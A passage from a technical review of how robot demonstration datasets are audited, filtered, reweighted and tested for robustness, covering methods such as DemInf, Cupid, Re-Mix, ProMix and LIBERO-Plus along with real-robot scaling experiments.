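The flagged frames make up 1.32% of the total duration. About three quarters of them, 102.43 hours, come from InternData-A1, which contains both real and simulated recordings. RoboMIND had 0.11 flagged hours out of 165.70. Ye and colleagues kept the flagged frames in the release and marked them so users can choose their own filter.

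The low total means that gross recording faults were rare, but it doesn't show that the demonstrations were good. The limits are generous. For motion jumps, the limit is the 99th percentile plus ten times the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles, calculated separately for each repository. If more than 1% of a repository's readings are wrong in the same way, they raise the limit that should catch them. The geometry check can instead flag a good demonstration if the model of the arm is poorly calibrated.

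A robot that smoothly places the cup beside the shelf would pass all four checks. Ye and colleagues therefore present the exclusion rate as an audit result and do not claim that removing the frames improves a policy.

### Grasps, forces and rare hazards

The first image of a demonstration of picking up a cup cannot show whether the operator will hold the cup by its handle or its rim, how hard the gripper will squeeze, or whether the cup will slip. A dataset could therefore score well for visual diversity even if it contains only one way of picking things up.

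Some of this information is missing from the recordings. Ye and colleagues tabulate 44 real-robot datasets, 16 of which list force, torque or touch among their signals. Only RoboMIND and its successor list failure labels, although two early grasping datasets record whether each grasp worked. Ye and colleagues warn that a simple success label can hide a slipping object or a grip that is too tight.

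Diversity scores are averages, so rare hazards barely affect them. Adding five recordings of a child's hand near the shelf to 50,000 ordinary ones would normally change the score by a small fraction of one per cent, however important those five might be. Measuring coverage of hazards requires listing the hazards and counting the recordings that show each one.

### When a diverse dataset made a model worse

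The DROID dataset contains about 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions, recorded in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA improved when its developers removed DROID from the training data. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) instead reports that the developers sharply reduced DROID's weight because the data hurt performance.

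Neither account gives the size of the effect or isolates its cause. Hejna and colleagues mention one hypothesis, that operators had too little supervision and behaved in too many different ways. This is compatible with the finding that DROID's images are less varied than those in typical image datasets. The scenes may vary too little to teach a model what to ignore, while the operators' actions may vary in ways that a model cannot predict from the images. The result comes from one model and one training mixture, so it does not show that DROID is harmful in general.

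### Scoring demonstrations by how predictable they are

The simplest filters are rules that delete failed attempts, long pauses or sudden jumps, but even these need exceptions. Shi and colleagues point out that pouring requires deliberate pauses, so a robot trained on data with every pause deleted could pull the jug away before the cup is full.

Hejna and colleagues developed a more general score called DemInf. It estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information between observations, S, and actions, A:

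I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the variety of actions in the dataset, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the observation. Suppose a cup stands on the left or the right equally often and operators always reach towards it. The actions have 1 bit of variety and no remaining uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If operators chose a side at random, the remaining uncertainty would be 1 bit and the mutual information would fall to 0. High mutual information is desirable here because the observation should determine the action, but high mutual information between the camera's viewpoint and the object is a sign of a possible shortcut.

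DemInf compresses each observation and each short action sequence into a few numbers. It compares each observation-action pair with its nearest neighbours to estimate the pair's contribution, then averages the contributions over each demonstration. Developers discard the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

Averaging the score over whole demonstrations is important because deleting individual low-scoring steps could remove the grasp. The score drops there because the exact moment the gripper closes is harder to predict than free movement towards an object. Long pauses raise the score because standing still is highly predictable, so Hejna and colleagues recommend removing them first.

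Filtering with DemInf improved performance by 5–10% on RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks with demonstrations from operators of differing skill. Results on real robots were less consistent. For two tasks with a Franka arm, half of the demonstrations were deliberately poor, and the researchers kept the half with the highest DemInf scores. Policies trained on this half did better than policies trained on a random half in both tasks, but for putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the filtered half.

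### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the policy

A predictable demonstration may still teach the wrong behaviour. Influence functions address this problem by estimating, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used them to connect demonstrations with success and failure.

Their method starts with a policy trained on all the data. The researchers run it on the robot and give each run a value R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then calculate whether giving a particular demonstration more weight would make the actions in those runs more likely:

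influence of a demonstration ≈ average over runs of [ R × total change in the log-probability of the run's actions ]

A demonstration gets a negative contribution score if it makes the actions in failed runs more likely. The researchers rank demonstrations by this score, then either remove the lowest-ranked ones or use the ranking to choose which new ones to add. On a real robot tying a figure-eight knot, these two uses raised the success rate by an average of 38%.

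Human ratings of quality were an imperfect guide to which demonstrations helped. On RoboMimic, DemInf selected higher-rated demonstrations than Cupid did, but policies trained on Cupid's selections performed as well or better. The amount of data worth removing depended on the task. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, while removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse at fitting a square nut onto a peg.

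Cupid needs trial runs, 25 for each of the real tasks and 100 for the simulated ones. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small validation set of good demonstrations. It computes a gradient for each step of a demonstration, which is the direction in which training on that step pushes the model's parameters. The method compares the gradient of each step in a training demonstration with those of all the validation steps and keeps the highest similarity. The demonstration's score is the average of these similarities over its steps.

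The researchers tested the method on 100 recordings of a robot grasping a banana, 40 of which were failures. A policy trained on 60 selected recordings succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 56.7% for the best rival filter. This dataset was easier to clean than many real ones, because every unwanted recording was a missed grasp and the researchers knew how many successes to keep. Selecting fewer than 60 recordings reduced coverage and lowered the success rate.

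Choosing individual steps caused the opposite problem to the one it caused with DemInf. The filter selected too many grasping moments and discarded the reaching movements before them. Lee and colleagues also applied the filter to 200 DROID recordings, 67 of them failures, and found that it separated successes from failures better than two rival filters. They did not test whether a policy trained on the selected recordings performed better.

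### Reweighting whole datasets

Scoring every demonstration in a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment takes a lot of computation. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts how often training draws from each domain, such as one kitchen or one laboratory's dataset. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises a model's loss on the worst-performing domain rather than its average loss.

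Giving the most weight to the domain with the highest loss would be a mistake, because its demonstrations may simply be noisy. Re-Mix therefore begins with a reference policy trained on the ordinary mixture. It then solves

min over θ, max over α: Σᵢ αᵢ [ Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference) ]

where Lᵢ is the loss on domain i and αᵢ is that domain's share of the mixture. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. The policy adjusts its parameters θ to reduce it, while the weights move towards the domains where it is largest. Developers finally train a new policy with the learned weights.

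*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) uses two domains to illustrate the benefit of weighting by excess loss, which is the policy's loss minus the reference's. On a noisy domain, the policy and the reference both have a loss of 0.90 and cannot improve, so the excess loss is 0. On a learnable domain, the policy has a loss of 0.60 and the reference 0.50, so the excess loss is 0.10. Weighting by excess loss therefore favours the learnable domain, while ordinary worst-case weighting favours the noisy one because its loss is higher.

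Differences in the scale of robot actions can distort the weights Re-Mix assigns to training domains. Hejna and colleagues showed this by replacing the actions in some real recordings with random numbers. When the real and random actions had different scales, Re-Mix gave the random domain 94% of the weight. Standardising each domain separately reduced the random domain's share to 16%.

Re-Mix outperformed equal weighting by 38% on average and human-selected weights by 32%. The subsets it produced remained competitive with only a quarter of the data. Its main drawback is that it requires training two additional policies before the final one.

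ProMix reduces the cost by finding the weights with a much smaller model. It also adds an entropy term, which rewards spreading the weight across domains. Sima and colleagues tested it on about 9,500 episodes from seven domains of Open X-Embodiment, with these success rates on real robots:

| Weighting | Average success | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to dataset size | 64.1% | 47.2% |
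| Equal | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Re-Mix, as reimplemented by Sima and colleagues | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without the reference policy | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| ProMix without the entropy term | 73.8% | 48.7% |

The difference in average success between Re-Mix and ProMix is within the margin of error. Weighting by size did worst on average, probably because half of the episodes showed table wiping. Without the entropy term, average success was higher than with equal weighting, but success in the worst domain was lower, so reporting only the average would have hidden that drop.

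### Removing differences in operators' speed

Operators can follow the same path at different speeds, which gives policies that use action chunking different training targets for almost identical images. If two operators reach for a cup from the same position, the slower one's chunk may end halfway there, while the faster one's ends at the handle.

Shi and colleagues wanted to remove this variation but keep different routes, such as approaching from the left or the right. Setting every movement to one speed would not work, because inserting a plug needs more care than crossing an empty table. Making all recordings the same length would also fail, because operators change speed at different points.

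Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the movement in each chunk by adding up the sizes of the gripper's displacements, after scaling each direction of motion to a common range.
2. Train a small model to predict this amount from the camera images. Its image encoder stays frozen, which encourages the model to learn the average for similar scenes instead of memorising individual recordings.
3. For each training example, find how many recorded steps come closest to the predicted amount of movement. The search covers 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal chunk length.
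4. Stretch or compress those steps to the normal length by interpolation.
5. Train the policy on the adjusted chunks.

For example, suppose a chunk has 30 steps and the model predicts 15 centimetres of movement. A fast operator covers this distance in 20 steps and a slow one in 45. The method converts both recordings into 30 steps covering 15 centimetres, without altering either operator's route.

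Shi and colleagues tested the method on four tasks (pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table) using GO-1, a robot model pre-trained on part of AgiBot World. Each trial received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit. The average rose from 0.46 to 0.49 when they adjusted only the pre-training data, to 0.50 when they adjusted only the fine-tuning data, and to 0.53 when they adjusted both. In the same tests, increasing the pre-training set from 100,000 to 250,000 demonstrations also produced a score of 0.53, so adjusting both datasets helped about as much as using 2.5 times as much pre-training data.

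Pouring improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32, while wiping rose only from 0.66 to 0.70. In a separate fine-tuning experiment on wiping and sandwich-making, 60 adjusted demonstrations gave better results than 120 unadjusted ones.

The method needs a controller precise enough to follow the altered movements, and it does not suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill. It might also weaken some recoveries. An operator may slow down after nearly dropping a cup for a good reason that the images do not show, and the method would pull that movement towards the average speed.

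### Does filtering remove useful behaviour?

One of Agia and colleagues' experiments shows how a quality score can favour a fragile strategy. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin, and in the other third it first lifted the bin into position. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, a change that the cameras could not detect and that made sliding unreliable.

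The policy trained on all the data tried to slide the bin in every trial and never succeeded. DemInf scored the lifting demonstrations lower because their movements varied more. It removed both sliding and lifting demonstrations, and the resulting policy still relied on sliding. Cupid traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84–88% of trials.

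However, Cupid had access to failures that occurred after the weight had changed. Before the change, sliding would have succeeded in its trial runs, and it might have ranked the lifting demonstrations as less useful. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Cupid can repair a known weakness than that it will preserve behaviour the robot will need in untested conditions.

Evidence about recoveries is more indirect, because these filtering studies did not count them separately. In the pen task, the deliberately poor demonstrations included dropped objects, and DemInf assumes that every demonstration eventually succeeds. A recording in which the operator drops the pen, picks it up and finishes the task contains a recovery that the filter may discard. The policy trained on all the demonstrations did slightly better than the one trained on filtered data, but Hejna and colleagues attribute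 this to the harder task needing more data. With only 15 trials per policy, the experiment cannot show whether discarding recoveries contributed.

Ye and colleagues describe a clothes-folding project in which extra expert demonstrations helped less and less, while human corrections recorded at the robot's own failure states continued to help. This suggests that corrections should be treated separately from ordinary demonstrations, because filtering by smoothness or predictability could remove them for the features that make them useful.

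Reweighting keeps rare recordings in the dataset, which Sima and colleagues see as an advantage over deletion. But it can give a domain so little weight that the effect is close to deletion. With seven domains and their setting for the entropy term, a domain whose excess loss was 0.5 below that of all the others would receive only about 0.1% of the weight. Reweighting also gives no special protection to rare recoveries within a large domain, because every demonstration in the domain has the same weight.

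### Which trials measured robustness

| Study | Conditions in the policy tests |
|---|---|
| Hejna and colleagues, DemInf | Ordinary task conditions |
| Lee and colleagues | Ordinary conditions, and a banana task learned from recordings of other objects |
| Agia and colleagues, Cupid | Ordinary conditions, a bin with altered weight, and a bookshelf where colour had been a misleading cue |
| Hejna and colleagues, Re-Mix | Task performance on WidowX and Franka arms |
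| Sima and colleagues, ProMix | Held-out tasks from seven recorded domains, with the worst domain reported |
| Shi and colleagues, speed adjustment | Familiar scenes, new objects and surroundings, and visual distractions, combined in one average |

Cupid has the clearest evidence of improved robustness to natural change. The speed-adjustment trials included changed scenes, but the average combines them with familiar ones, so it is unclear which scenes the gain came from. In the banana test with other objects, the filter selected training data using ten successful banana demonstrations, so the researchers had specified the new object in advance.

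None of these trials included an attacker or poisoned recordings. In distributionally robust optimisation, "robust" means robust to different mixtures of the recorded domains, but an attacker can create an image that belongs to none of them.

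## Simulation experiments on unfamiliar conditions

When researchers move a real camera, other conditions usually change too, such as the daylight and the exact positions of objects. In a simulator, they can rerun a task and change only the camera. They also know the value of every factor, so they can build a dataset with a chosen link between viewpoint and object. However, simulators simplify images and physics, so they are better for showing what a policy is sensitive to than for predicting how often a real robot will succeed.

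### Seven ways to change a familiar task

LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks whose tests closely resemble their training data, has 40 tasks for one robot arm, divided into four suites of ten named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. For *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 14,000 altered versions of these tasks. They removed versions that all or nearly all of their test models could solve and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. Each version applies one of seven kinds of change.

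The table gives three models' success rates before that filtering. All three had learned from large robot or video datasets before their developers fine-tuned them on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster, more precise variant of OpenVLA, π0 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and UniVLA learns partly from video.

| Change | What varies | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
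|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera | Distance, position around the scene, tilt | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot start | Initial joint angles | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording | A language model rewrites the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
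| Sensor noise | Blur, fog, distortion | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Several models' scores fell from about 95% to below 30% when the camera or the robot's starting position changed. Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, which fits a 2° camera tilt but not the versions that double the camera's distance or move it far around the scene.

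Part of the difference between models comes from their hardware. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without it scored only 16.8% under camera changes. In another test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera working. Three models still succeeded in 43–67% of trials, which helps explain why lighting changes affected them so little. A laboratory concerned that its camera might be moved could therefore add a second camera as well as more data.

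Fei and colleagues also credit diverse training data for the robustness of π0 and the related π0-Fast, but the scores give this limited support. Under camera changes, π0-Fast, which encodes its actions differently, scored 66.4%, while π0 scored only 15.8%. π0 also had one of the lowest scores for changed starting positions.

In the layout tests, five of the models lost little performance when unfamiliar objects appeared on the table, but performance dropped sharply when the target moved. A single score would hide this difference. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where to reach.

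### Why rewording seemed harmless

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when the instructions changed, even though some rewrites were drastic, such as replacing "plate" with a description of a flat surface used for holding food. The model might have interpreted the new wording correctly or completed the tasks without using the instructions.

Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed in the Object suite and dropped sharply only in the Long suite. When they then named a different object from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models usually still picked up the original object.

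OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on reworded tasks in the Object suite but 53.2% in the Goal suite. The apparent robustness in the Object suite came from a shortcut, because the scene is enough to identify the task and a policy can learn to act on the image alone. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. More phrasings of the same request would not remove this shortcut. The data would need broader semantic coverage, with the same scene paired with different instructions and different correct actions.

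### Training on varied demonstrations

Fei and colleagues also built a training set of more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. They replayed the movements from LIBERO's original demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. Before a final filter, the set had 4,000 demonstrations for each of five kinds of change and 2,400 for a sixth, extra objects. They then took a version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained on all four LIBERO suites and trained it for another 100,000 steps on a mixture that included the new data.

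| Change | Varied in the training set? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot start | No | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Light | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Sensor noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout | Extra objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Total | | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The camera gain of 37.2 points is the model's improvement over its own earlier score. Fei and colleagues describe it as the margin over the next best model, but π0-Fast scored 65.1% without the varied data, which makes that margin 27.7 points.

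The way Fei and colleagues made the data explains the weak result for changed starting positions. A recorded movement works only from roughly the position where it began, so replaying it cannot show the robot how to start from somewhere else. They left out moved targets because automatically generated movements were not reliable enough. The new demonstrations varied what the robot saw and the instructions it received, but added almost no new movements. Even after the extra training, the model scored 30.3% on changed starting positions, well below the 46.2% that UniVLA reached without the varied data.

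The training and test sets use different textures, noise settings, instructions and arrangements of extra objects, and the training cameras are 5° away from the test cameras. But both sets contain the same 40 tasks and mostly the same kinds of change, and 5° is small when the test cameras range over tens of degrees. The experiment therefore shows that a model can handle new examples of the kinds of change it was trained on. Starting position was the only kind of change absent from training, and the only one on which the model still failed most of the time.

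The experiment also increased the volume and diversity of the data together. LIBERO's original 40 tasks have 50 demonstrations each, or 2,000 in all, so the new set is about ten times as large. The experiment did not include a comparison model trained for another 100,000 steps on ordinary demonstrations. New viewpoints are still the most likely cause of the camera gain, given its size, but the gains of two or three points for light and background could have come from longer training.

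The new wording helped little where instructions matter. On reworded tasks in the Goal suite, the score rose only from 47.6% to 55.1%.

### Results from 2026

LIBERO-Plus has become a standard test for later models, but a score means little unless the reader knows which demonstrations the model trained on. In the table, "ordinary" means that the final training stage used only the original LIBERO demonstrations, and "varied" means that it included the LIBERO-Plus set. The figures for π0.5, the successor to π0, are simple averages over the four suites. They come from *See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used π0.5 as the baseline for a method of compressing images.

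| Model | Ordinary | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | 67.9% | 79.5% |
| *MemoryVLA++* (2026) | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| π0.5 | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| *Leap-VLA* (2026) | 69.2% | |
| ABot-M0, tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) | 80.0% | |
| Cosmos Policy, listed in *CogACT2* (2026) | 82.2% | |
| *StellaVLA* (2026) | 85.1% | |

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher total of 87.8%, but it describes its training data as "the official demonstrations", which could refer to either set.

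In the MemoryVLA++ experiment, both versions trained for 60,000 steps, and the varied data still added 9.6 points. This removes one doubt about the original experiment, that the gain came from unequal training length. However, the number of distinct demonstrations still differed, so the amount of data could also explain the gain.

Several models trained on ordinary data now outperform the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on the varied set. Some may have been trained on varied data earlier. π0.5, for example, was pre-trained on large robot datasets. Cosmos Policy scored 82.2% without any robot pre-training, so such pre-training cannot account for all of the progress. Leap-VLA succeeded in 68.4% of the tests with changed starting positions, more than twice the score of OpenVLA-OFT with varied data. StellaVLA, which receives a structured demonstration as input, gained 23.5 points over a comparable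 model under camera changes. It gained only 0.1 points under layout changes, because the demonstration no longer matched where the objects were.

Varied data also helped the stronger π0.5, but less evenly. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, its average score under camera changes rose from 66.4% to 93.8%. Its scores fell in all four suites for changed starting positions (from an average of 78.6% to 70.2%) and for reworded instructions (from 87.3% to 79.8%). The scores for changed starting positions may have fallen because 20,000 replays of the usual movements tied the model more closely to the usual starting positions. The fall for reworded instructions is harder to explain, because the training set included thousands of new instructions.

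These falls may partly reflect differences between training runs. *CogACT2* reports an overall score of 84.4% for π0.5 on ordinary data, almost the same as Feng and colleagues' average, but 78.4% rather than 66.4% under camera changes and 73.6% rather than 78.6% for changed starts. Scores for one kind of change can therefore differ by 5 to 12 points between reports on the same model. The camera gain is too large to be explained by this variation, but repeated training runs are needed to confirm the losses.

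### Shortcut trials with a fixed number of demonstrations

Xing and colleagues ran smaller experiments that separate diversity from volume more cleanly. They used LIBERO's Spatial suite, which has ten tasks. In each task the robot has to put a bowl on a red plate, and the bowl starts in a different place. They removed a second bowl from the scene so that only one object could be the target.

The researchers built each training set from two parts, which showed different bowl positions from different ranges of viewpoints. For every task, they rendered each of LIBERO's 50 original movements from four random viewpoints, which gave 200 demonstrations. They could therefore widen the range of viewpoints without adding demonstrations. At test time they swapped the pairings, showing the policy each part's bowl positions from the other part's viewpoints.

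Success alone would not show why a policy failed, so people also watched the videos and scored each trial. A trial scored 1 if the policy clearly performed the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if the attempt was ambiguous, and 0 if the policy attempted the requested task, even if it failed.

Widening the viewpoint ranges or moving the two ranges closer together reduced shortcuts in all three models tested: a diffusion policy that receives no instruction, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0. The models never succeeded on the swapped pairings when the ranges were narrow and far apart, but sometimes did when the ranges were wider or closer. Shortcut use declined before success appeared, so at first policies attempted the right task but failed. π0 took the shortcut despite its large-scale pre-training, which suggests that a narrow fine-tuning set can undo the benefit of broad earlier data.

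More bowl positions helped the two models that take language instructions but not the diffusion policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that, without language input, the diffusion policy could not identify which parts of the image mattered. This part of the experiment is less tightly controlled because each extra position also added 200 demonstrations.

Another trial raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own. MiniVLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero, as the mutual-information formula predicts, although the test positions and viewpoints had not changed. A team that sets up a new camera for every task could collect a dataset that looks more diverse but train a worse policy.

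The size of these effects is weak evidence about ordinary datasets, because Xing and colleagues chose the viewpoint ranges to capture the point at which each model switched from the shortcut to the real task. They also used different settings for different models, and the ten-viewpoint result comes from MiniVLA alone.

They also tried to repair an existing dataset by editing its images. They fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful runs from two simulated environments, each with its own objects and tasks. The model ignored every instruction that conflicted with the scene, which gave it a shortcut score of 1.0. The researchers then cut the target object out of each image, filled the gap, pasted in a target from elsewhere in the dataset and put the original object back as a distraction. With the edited images, the score fell to 0.68, so most of the shortcut remained.

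### Domain randomisation

In a simulator, the standard way to produce varied data is domain randomisation. Before each demonstration, a program draws settings such as the lighting, textures and camera position at random from chosen ranges. An expert, often another program, then performs the task. The policy learns to minimise its average loss over all the settings:

min over θ: E [ L(θ, ξ) ]

where ξ is one random draw of the settings and L is the loss on demonstrations recorded under them. The hope is that a new room will look to the policy like one more draw.

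If the program chooses the simulation settings independently of the task, the robot can't learn to infer the task from them. Randomisation therefore prevents the kind of shortcut that the dataset with one viewpoint per task created. But it covers only the factors and ranges that the programmer thought to include. Training also minimises the average error across these conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will withstand a disturbance that an attacker has optimised.

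*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding randomised demonstrations affected performance on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. A model trained on 50 demonstrations per task from clean, unrandomised scenes succeeded in 50.3% of tests in clean scenes. Adding 100 randomised demonstrations per task raised this to 78.5%, and adding 500 raised it to 88.2%.

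The test scenes were clean, so this gain of 38 points cannot be a gain in robustness. The model improved because it had previously seen too few examples of the tasks, and 25,000 extra clean demonstrations might have helped as much. Robustness was tested in randomised scenes, where the model with all the data scored 88.3%, nearly identical to its score in clean ones. π0.5, also trained on both clean and randomised data, scored 82.7% in clean scenes and 76.8% in randomised ones. The same kind of data can therefore close the gap between clean and randomised scenes for one model but only partly for another.

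The stage at which randomised data is introduced also matters. Pre-training on 25,000 randomised demonstrations and then fine-tuning on the small clean set gave 79.7% in clean scenes, compared with 88.2% for training on both together. Pre-training on Open X-Embodiment before the same fine-tuning lowered the score from 50.3% to 30.2%. The variety of lighting and texture in the randomised RoboTwin data did not make up for a mismatch in the robot and its tasks. On a set of 24 humanoid tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, pre-training on this data reduced success from 53.8% to 33.3%.

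### When two conditions change at once

Several conditions may change at once, as when a cleaner nudges the camera and moves a lamp. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair. They left out rewording the instructions because the model largely ignored them.

Two changes will normally do more damage than one. The question is whether they do more than their separate effects predict. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change spoils the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, then

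s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ ÷ s₀₀

Fei and colleagues use a related measure, the covariance of the two changes among successful trials. It is negative exactly when s₁₁ is lower than this formula predicts. The predictions below use OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% success rate on unchanged tasks as s₀₀.

| Pair of changes | Each alone | Predicted together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
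| Background and sensor noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Camera and sensor noise | 57.3%, 71.5% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Camera and robot start | 57.3%, 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Layout and light | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

Results for all 15 pairs were worse than predicted, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. Most surprisingly, a new background seemed almost harmless on its own but did much more damage once the camera had moved. One explanation is that the policy uses several cues to locate objects, so it can manage without one by relying on another, but not without both.

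A developer who tests each change separately will therefore overestimate how well a robot copes in a real home. Training data that varies one condition at a time may also leave a robot unprepared for combined changes. The LIBERO-Plus training set is organised by single kinds of change, but Fei and colleagues ran the paired tests only on a model that had not trained on it, so the results do not show whether this data helps with combinations. Domain randomisation can combine changes automatically by varying several settings in the same scene, but the RoboTwin scores do not separate single changes from combined ones.

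## Real-robot experiments on the diversity of demonstrations

When a robot moves from a laboratory to someone's kitchen, the table, lighting, clutter and cup all change at once. Simulators are good at changing these one at a time. To find out how much varied demonstrations help when everything changes together, researchers have to take a real robot from room to room and count how often it succeeds.

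Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied the diversity of demonstrations on an unusually large scale in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials, testing only with objects or in places absent from the training data. Later studies of diversity build on their results.

### More places or more recordings?

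Lin and colleagues focused on two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a drinking bottle, pours water into a mug and sets the bottle down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mat, facing forward. People recorded the demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which is easy to carry between buildings. Each policy learned a single task.

The researchers varied the object while keeping the place fixed, then varied the place while keeping the object fixed, and then varied both by giving each place its own object. Each version of the experiment had up to 32 objects, places or pairs, with 120 demonstrations of each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these, using between one in 32 and all of the demonstrations. This let them compare training on a few demonstrations from each of many places with training on many demonstrations from each of a few places.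 A tester awarded up to three points for each step of the task, and the final score was the share of available points earned, with 1 being perfect.

Policies trained on just eight objects scored above 0.8 on unseen objects, and those trained on 32 scored above 0.9. New places were harder for the policies than new objects. Adding places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, whereas adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. When the place and the object both varied, a quarter of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them.

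The remaining gap to a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score ≈ β × N^α

N is the number of objects, places or pairs, and α is negative, so each doubling of N removes the same fraction of the gap. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues' policy scored 0.933 with 32 pairs. They predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, but they did not test this. These figures imply an α of about −0.5, so halving the gap takes roughly four times as many pairs. Each curve has only six points, too few to estimate whether some errors would remain however many places the data covered.

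### The 32-place recipe

Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or roughly 50 per pair. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places but made almost no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using a different object in each of about 32 places and recording 50 demonstrations per place. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger.

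| Task | Average success in eight unseen places | Standard deviation between places |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Placing a mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
| Unplugging a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

Each average comes from 40 trials, five in each room, which gives a standard error of 6 to 7 points for pouring. Five trials are too few to judge a single room. Even if every room were equally easy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points between rooms for pouring. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether some kitchens are much harder than others, which matters to someone who will use the robot in only one kitchen.

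Success also depends on how the policy's image encoder, the part that turns camera images into features, is trained. The researchers compared four policies that learned from the same varied pouring demonstrations. When they updated all the parameters of an encoder that had already learned from ordinary photographs, the policy scored 0.90. Training only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute, gave 0.72. Freezing the encoder gave 0.00, and training one from scratch gave 0.03. Laboratories often adapt large VLAs by freezing most of the model, so they may gain less from varied demonstrations than these success rates suggest. However, the experiment used a smaller kind of policy that takes no instructions.

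### Many scenes against many tasks

Shi and colleagues asked whether diversity also helps when a model learns many tasks before a laboratory fine-tunes it. They drew three pre-training sets from AgiBot World, each a tenth of the collection. They pre-trained GO-1 on each set, then fine-tuned each resulting model on the same demonstrations of the four household tasks from their speed-adjustment trials.

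| Pre-training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A random tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| A tenth of the tasks, chosen for their relevance | 0.36 |
| A random tenth of the episodes from every task | 0.46 |

The broad set produced better results even though only 59.2% of its episodes involved the skills that the four test tasks required, compared with 71.1% in the set of chosen tasks.

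Some tests added visual distractions, and others changed the objects and surroundings. The broad set beat the few-scenes set by 0.13 in both kinds of test, but beat the few-tasks set by only 0.09 and 0.08. Shi and colleagues conclude that scene diversity matters more than skill diversity when conditions change.

The averages suggest a narrower conclusion, that scene diversity improved performance generally, with no sign of an extra gain when conditions changed. If familiar and changed conditions count equally in the averages, the benefits of many scenes and of many tasks must both have been about 0.13 in familiar scenes. So when conditions changed, the benefit of many scenes stayed about the same, while the benefit of many tasks shrank. The comparison is also imperfect, because keeping only a tenth of the scenes probably removed any task that operators had recorded only in the others.

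### What more of the same data would buy

Shi and colleagues then kept the broad mixture and increased its size. The average score was 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. They fitted the curve

y = 1.24x^−0.08

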